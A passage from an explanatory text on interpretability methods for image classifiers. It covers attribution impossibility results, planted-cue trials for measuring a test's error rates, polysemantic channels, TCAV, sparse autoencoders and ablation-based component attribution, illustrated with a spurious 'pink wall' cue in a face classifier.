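Planted cues show how often a method fails on particular networks. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some failures are unavoidable for all methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the change in the output, and linear if its attributions for a sum of functions equal the sum of its attributions for each function.

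The theorem concerns how the output behaves when a feature changes within some neighbourhood of the image, for example whether the output changes at all. It assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the image does little to determine its behaviour elsewhere, and that the baseline does not lie entirely within the neighbourhood. Under these conditions, no rule for inferring the output's behaviour from the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

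The pink channel illustrates why. Compare its part of the score, which reaches 4 at an activation of 1.5, with two other functions that have the same values at 0 and 1.5:

| Function | Contribution along the line | Influence along the line | Slope at the pink image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 | 4 | 8/3 | 4 |
| Reaches 4 at an activation of 1, then stays flat | 4 | 8/3 | 0 |
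| Reaches 5 at an activation of 1, then falls to 4 | 4 | 8/3 | −2 |

A slightly pinker wall would raise the score in the first network, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third. Completeness requires the contribution to be the same in all three, so it cannot distinguish them.

Contributions based on path-averaged influence meet both requirements if the layer's units are treated as the inputs of $g$. They are complete when the gradients exist along almost all of the line, and they are linear because differentiation and averaging are linear. Using the influences themselves, which are not complete, doesn't help, because anyone who knows an activation and its baseline can convert the influence into the contribution whenever the two values differ.

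Whether the richness condition holds depends on the slice. Several ReLU layers above the slice can usually represent functions like the three in the table. If $g$ is only the final linear layer, the theorem doesn't apply, because the influences are the layer's weights, which determine its behaviour everywhere. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient at the image if the changes are sufficiently small.

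The theorem guarantees only that failures exist, and trained networks may rarely resemble the worst cases. The theorem also does not rule out success on a different question, such as what happens when the researcher sets the pink channel to zero. In all three networks, this lowers the score by 4, exactly as the contribution predicts, though the two can differ when channels interact. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as in an ablation or a test with edited photographs.

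Other theorems rely on correlated features instead of complicated functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing importance to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has a computer-checked proof, concerns feature rankings across equally good models. If two features are strongly correlated, one model may rely mainly on the first and another on the second, so a complete ranking of the features cannot be both faithful to each model and the same for all of them.

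### Measuring the error rates of one's own test

Published rates for hospital tags say little about pink walls in a small collection of faces. It is better to measure the rates on the same kind of network, with cues like the suspected one. The face classifier trains on only about 285 photographs, so training dozens of copies is feasible. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare many cues that resemble the suspected one, such as walls of different colours and textures, and plant each in as many images as the real cue occupies.
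2. For each cue, train one network with it and a matching one without it.
3. Add the cue to new photographs to find out which networks' outputs really depend on it.
4. Choose the layer, the ranking and the threshold using some of the cues, and set the others aside.
5. Run the complete test on the networks for the remaining cues, without knowing which have a planted cue.
6. Count the detections and false alarms, and calculate their confidence intervals.

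Varying the cue matters more than varying the seed. Testing forty networks with the same pink wall would show how well the test finds that wall, but not walls in general. The third step must also include the clean networks, because a large area of strong colour may change their scores too. It must stay separate from the test, because the two will agree automatically if they use the same edited photographs.

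The complete test includes the search for a suspicious channel. If the researcher would normally look through 512 channels in three layers and report the most suspicious one, they should do the same in every network in the trial. The false-alarm rate then applies to the whole search, so it accounts for the number of channels.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researcher sets aside 40 cues for the final trial and trains 80 networks, 40 with a planted cue and 40 without. Adding the cues to new photographs shows that 24 of the networks with a planted cue depend on it, while the other 16 and all the clean networks do not.

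| Networks | Number | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue, output depends on it | 24 | 18 |
| Planted cue, output does not depend on it | 16 | 2 |
| Clean | 40 | 4 |

The detection rate is 18 out of 24, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 88%. If the researcher had assumed that every planted network learned its cue, the rate would have been 20 out of 40, or 50%, which would have understated the test's performance. The false-alarm rate in the clean networks is 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 23%.

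The chance that a flagged cue was learned also depends on how many of the researcher's suspected cues were learned. If half were, the chance is 88%. If only one in ten was, the chance is 45%, and a false-alarm rate of 23% would lower it to 27%. The researcher can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the test will then miss more learned cues, and both rates must be measured again on cues that weren't used to choose the threshold.

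The researcher needs many networks to establish a very low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need to test at least 59 clean networks and get no false alarms.

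## Cues spread over many channels

In the invented network, one channel responds to the pink wall and nothing else. Real networks often have no such dedicated channel for a cue. One channel can respond to several unrelated things, and a network can spread its response to one cue over so many channels that none of them stands out.

### Channels with several meanings

Researchers call a channel *polysemantic* when it responds to unrelated things. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues found a channel near the output of a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a channel in InceptionV1, an older network, that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles.

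One explanation is *superposition*. A layer with 512 channels has room for only 512 features if their directions must all be at right angles, so a network that learns more has to let some overlap. Hesse and colleagues expect overlap mainly between things that rarely appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror. By that reasoning, a pink wall in just one photograph could share a channel with almost anything.

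To find polysemantic channels, they look for channels that matter to two classes, as measured by activation times gradient. A shared feature such as fur could explain the overlap, so they also check which channels in the previous layer drive the channel for each class. They compare the two sets of drivers by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. They count the channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. The clock and cauliflower channel narrowly qualified, with a score of 0.47.

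This search would miss a channel that responds to Blair's face in most photographs and to the wall in one, because both kinds of photograph belong to the same class. But a researcher can make the same comparison between photographs. Suppose an eye channel and a pink channel in the previous layer contribute 2 and 0.1 to the suspect channel on ordinary photographs of Blair, and 0.2 and 1.5 on the pink one. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of contributions is 0.18, which suggests that the channel detects something different in the pink photograph.

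Ablating a polysemantic channel removes everything it detects. If a channel responds to pink walls and dark ties, and Blair is wearing a dark tie in the pink photograph, a drop in his score could come from losing either the wall or the tie. Replacing the activations only at positions on the wall separates the two effects, as long as the receptive fields are small enough to exclude the tie.

Hesse and colleagues go further and split the channel in two without changing the network's output. On average, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation for its own feature and −9% for the other, while the second had 125% for its own feature and −21% for the other.

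Labelling tools can hide a channel's rare second meaning. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced SemanticLens, a tool that collects the images that activate each channel most and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and averages the results. A user can then search the channels for "palm tree" or "watermark", and a separate calculation estimates how much each channel contributes to a class.

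In a ResNet-50, the search found channels for palm trees and carts that contributed to the class "ox". Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures with these cues but no ox. When the pictures contained a single cue, a real ox received a higher ox score than a generated picture more than 98% of the time. When they combined a person, a cart and palm trees, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of them. The network also relied on spurious or background features in all 26 other classes they examined, such as snow for "shovel".

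These cues occur in many training images. SemanticLens used 30 images per channel for ImageNet, so a single pink photograph would contribute at most a thirtieth of the average, and the other 29 would determine the channel's label.

### One cue in two channels

The opposite problem arises when several channels share a cue. Suppose the invented network has no pink channel, but two channels, $z_a$ and $z_b$, that both respond partly to pink:

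$$g=z_1+4\max(0,\;p-0.5),\qquad p=0.6\,z_a+0.8\,z_b .$$

The pink photograph gives $z_a=0.9$ and $z_b=1.2$, so $p=1.5$ and Blair's score is 4.5, as before. The two channels have influences of $4\times 0.6=2.4$ and $4\times 0.8=3.2$. If a dozen other channels in the layer have influences between 2 and 3.5 on this photograph, neither of these two looks unusual.

The cue lies along the direction $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1. The influence of the direction is the projection of the gradient onto it:

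$$\chi_v=\nabla g\cdot v=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}=0.6\times 2.4+0.8\times 3.2=4 .$$

The two channels contribute 1.44 and 2.56 to this total. A single channel is also a direction of length 1, with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so the total of 4 can be compared with the channels' own influences. Averaging over a distribution of interest does not change the formula. A researcher who has already computed the internal influence of every channel can multiply each one by the matching entry of $v$ and add the results, without computing any new gradients.

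With two channels, the direction's influence can be at most about 1.4 times the larger of the two. This limit rises with the number of channels. If 100 channels share the cue equally, each has an influence of 0.4, less than the face channel's 1, while the direction still has an influence of 4. Each channel's activation is 0.15, so setting one to zero lowers the score by 0.06. Ranking the channels by influence would put the face first, and ablating them one at a time would not show that the wall mattered.

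To ablate the direction, the researcher changes only the component of the activations that lies along it:

$$z'=z-(z\cdot v-c)\,v .$$

Here $c$ is the component's value on ordinary photographs. With $c=0.1$, Blair's score on the pink photograph falls from 4.5 to 0.5, whether the cue occupies two channels or 100.

The direction has to be computed from images of the cue, not from the gradient, because influence is always largest along the gradient. In a layer of 512 channels that each have an influence of 0.5, the gradient direction has an influence of about 11, even if the network has learned no unusual cue. Directions computed in the same way from images of grey, blue and green walls make a good comparison.

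### Signs that the single-channel test has failed

The clearest sign that a cue is spread over many channels is that pasting the wall into photographs raises Blair's score, but no channel stands out in the ranking and no single ablation removes the effect.

Dreyer and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to repair a VGG16 network for detecting skin cancer. The network had learned to use red skin, plasters and rulers as cues. They removed 40 of the 512 channels in its second-to-last layer, having linked each of the 40 to such cues. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the cues. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20 percentage points. Retraining on images with artificially added cues worked much better. The paper doesn't establish where the remaining sensitivity came from, but channels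 that respond to red skin and weren't labelled as doing so are an obvious candidate.

The cue may also depend on several layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained parts of vision models on data with and without a misleading cue, and found that no single layer was responsible for learning it. Earlier layers mostly encoded the cue, while later layers mostly lost the features the network should have used.

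Before concluding that the cue is spread over many channels, the researcher should replace all the layer's activations with those from a version of the photograph with a grey wall. If all the information from the image passes through that layer, the wall's effect must disappear. If it doesn't, the code may contain a mistake, or the network may have a connection that skips the layer, as residual networks do within each block.

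The next step is to replace channels cumulatively, starting with those that contribute most to the difference between the pink and grey versions. In the example with 100 channels, setting 34 to zero removes half of the wall's effect, and setting 67 to zero removes all of it. If the effect disappears after replacing two or three channels, a few redundant channels carry the cue, and group ablations are enough. If it takes dozens, ranking channels is a poor way to describe the cue, and the researcher should measure something else.

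### Directions from examples

TCAV measures the projection in the two-channel example, along a direction that a linear probe has learned from images of the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, used only 30 images of each concept to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and keep only concepts with consistent results. This takes little compute, because the network processes each image only once and the probes are small. For a cue that occurs in one photograph, most of the effort goes into finding or editing enough other images that contain it.

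The usual TCAV score is the wrong summary for a rare cue because it measures the share of a class's images on which the direction has a positive influence and ignores how large that influence is. If only one of Blair's 100 photographs has the wall, and the direction has a positive influence on that photograph and none on the others, the TCAV score is 0.01. The significance test compares the TCAV score with 0.5, so this result would look like strong evidence that pink does not raise the classifier's score for Blair. On real photographs, the influence would rarely be exactly zero, and its sign would depend on whatever else the direction had picked up. It is better to compute the projection on photographs with the wall and report its size.

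Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a planted cue by writing captions such as "cab" on images of cabs, zebras and cucumbers. They trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. TCAV's results closely matched this check. When 50 people answered the same question using heatmaps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

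The choice of comparison images affects what the direction represents. If the concept images show pink walls and the others are random photographs, the direction may represent walls in general. Kim and colleagues' *relative* version contrasts two concepts, so a researcher could compare pink walls with walls of other colours. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a direction can also mix related concepts, differ between layers, and depend on where the concept appears in the image. Position matters here because walls usually fill the edges of a photograph. A direction learned from whole grids of activations might respond to "pink at the edges", while one learned from channel averages would not depend on position.

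*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests directions more directly by training networks not to depend on them. It adds a penalty to the training objective equal to the average squared attribution of the output to the concept's direction. The experiment used a version of Waterbirds in which the background perfectly predicted the bird, so the labels alone did not favor using the bird over the background. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling in all three ways of training tested. A background cue in a large network can therefore be so close to a single direction that penalizing attribution to that direction controls the cue's influence.

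However, erasing the direction does not always erase the cue. After Fel and colleagues projected out the direction, the background could still be encoded in how activations varied together, which a quadratic probe can detect but a linear probe cannot. If ablating the pink direction leaves part of the wall's effect, the network may encode the rest this way.

### Directions without a suspect

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without being told what to find. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at once:

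$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j .$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $n_j$ and an activation $f_j(x)$. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains that training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |f_j(x)|$, that keeps most features inactive. There are usually far more features than channels. If $n_j$ has length 1, the influence of feature $j$ is again a projection, $\nabla g\cdot n_j$, so the researcher can rank features the same way as channels.

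In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP's image model, a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. They set individual features to high values and measured how CLIP's output shifted among 5,000 words. In a sample from one layer, features could steer the output to about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for the layer's own units. Most of this advantage comes from having more features than units, since a similar share of each could steer the output (10% to 15% in the deeper layers).

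They also found features for land and water backgrounds, and suppressing selected features improved classification on Waterbirds. The middle layers worked best. But the features were only relatively sparse. A typical patch activated 300 to 700 of them, so a person looking for one odd cue would still have a long list to check.

Fel and colleagues automated that search on chest X-rays. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify spurious features, then trained the classifier not to depend on them. Worst-group accuracy again reached its ceiling, this time without anyone naming the cue in advance. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer for features that the model relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which people had found earlier.

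All these cues are common in the training data, and there is good reason to doubt that the same methods would find a wall in one photograph. Suppose a cue adds an amount $c$ along its own direction in a share $\gamma$ of the patches, and no existing feature represents it. Giving it a feature reduces the average training loss by

$$\gamma\left(c-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $c$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. If the wall filled one photograph out of 60,000, an equally strong pattern in 1% of the patches would reduce the loss 600 times as much. When the number of features is limited, the common pattern will get one first. Training may also skip the wall altogether, because some researchers train on a random sample of patches, as *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does.

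The autoencoder might then represent the wall as a mixture of "reddish", "smooth" and "bright", which spreads the cue over several features again. Or it might leave the wall out, since its output only approximates the original activations. The researcher can test for this omission by replacing the layer's activations with the approximation and pasting the wall in again. If the wall no longer raises Blair's score, the autoencoder has lost the cue, and an unremarkable list of features isn't evidence that the classifier doesn't use it. Adding many edited photographs with pink walls to the autoencoder's training data would help, but a researcher would do that only if they already suspected pink walls.

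### Estimating the effects of ablations

Component attribution can be done without interpreting any channel or direction. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a method called *COAR*, which sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of a network's filters to zero and records the output for an image. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which filters were ablated. Each filter's coefficient estimates how much it adds to the output, averaged over many combinations of other missing filters.

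The coefficients predicted the results of new random ablations fairly well. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs when 5% of the filters were removed. Predictions made by adding up the effects of removing each filter alone had a correlation of 0.34. Internal influence and conductance had low correlations in all three networks tested.

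Internal influence may have done badly partly because Shah and colleagues used Captum's function, which doesn't multiply influences by activations. But conductance, which accounts for the size of activations, also did badly. Neither measure is a safe substitute for ablating many channels together.

COAR takes a lot of compute. Shah and colleagues ran each image through the network 50,000 times for a small ResNet-18, 100,000 times for the ResNet-50 and 200,000 times for a vision transformer. With a fifth as many runs, the correlation for the ResNet-18 fell only from 0.7 to 0.65.

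To edit a network, they compare each filter's coefficients on two sets of images and remove the filters whose effects differ most. On Waterbirds, they removed 210 of the ResNet-50's filters using only 20 training images from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 64% to 83%, and average accuracy did not fall. They also planted a blue square in half of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10. Adding the square to test images lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 of its 2,306 filters raised accuracy on these images to 84%, and changed accuracy on images without the square by no more than one percentage point.

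The planted-square experiment gives better evidence about testing for a suspected cue, because it identified the filters from only ten pairs of images with and without the square. A researcher could use the same design with pink and grey walls. But the square appeared in half of the aeroplane images, or 2,500 training images, and nobody has shown that the method can isolate a cue learned from a single image. The numbers of filters removed, 25 and 210, also don't measure how widely the network spreads each cue, since the experimenters choose how many to remove and a smaller set might have worked.

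Other researchers have removed background cues by changing fewer, larger parts of a model. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) selected ten components of each model that were associated with the location but not the bird. Replacing all ten with their average values raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for every model tested.

Random group ablations can also reveal channels that substitute for each other. The earlier network, for example, uses the larger of two pink activations, 1.5 and 1.4. Removing the second channel alone has no effect, but when 10% of channels are removed at random, the second channel's regression coefficient is about 0.36 because some runs remove both.

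For a small network, the researcher can skip the regression and ablate every channel and every pair of channels. The face classifier's two convolutional layers have 70 channels in total, which gives 70 single ablations and 2,415 pairs. Running all of them on the pink photograph and its grey-walled copy takes about 5,000 forward passes. This would catch any pair in which each channel can compensate for the loss of the other, but for a cue shared by dozens of channels, the researcher would still need to test a direction or larger groups.
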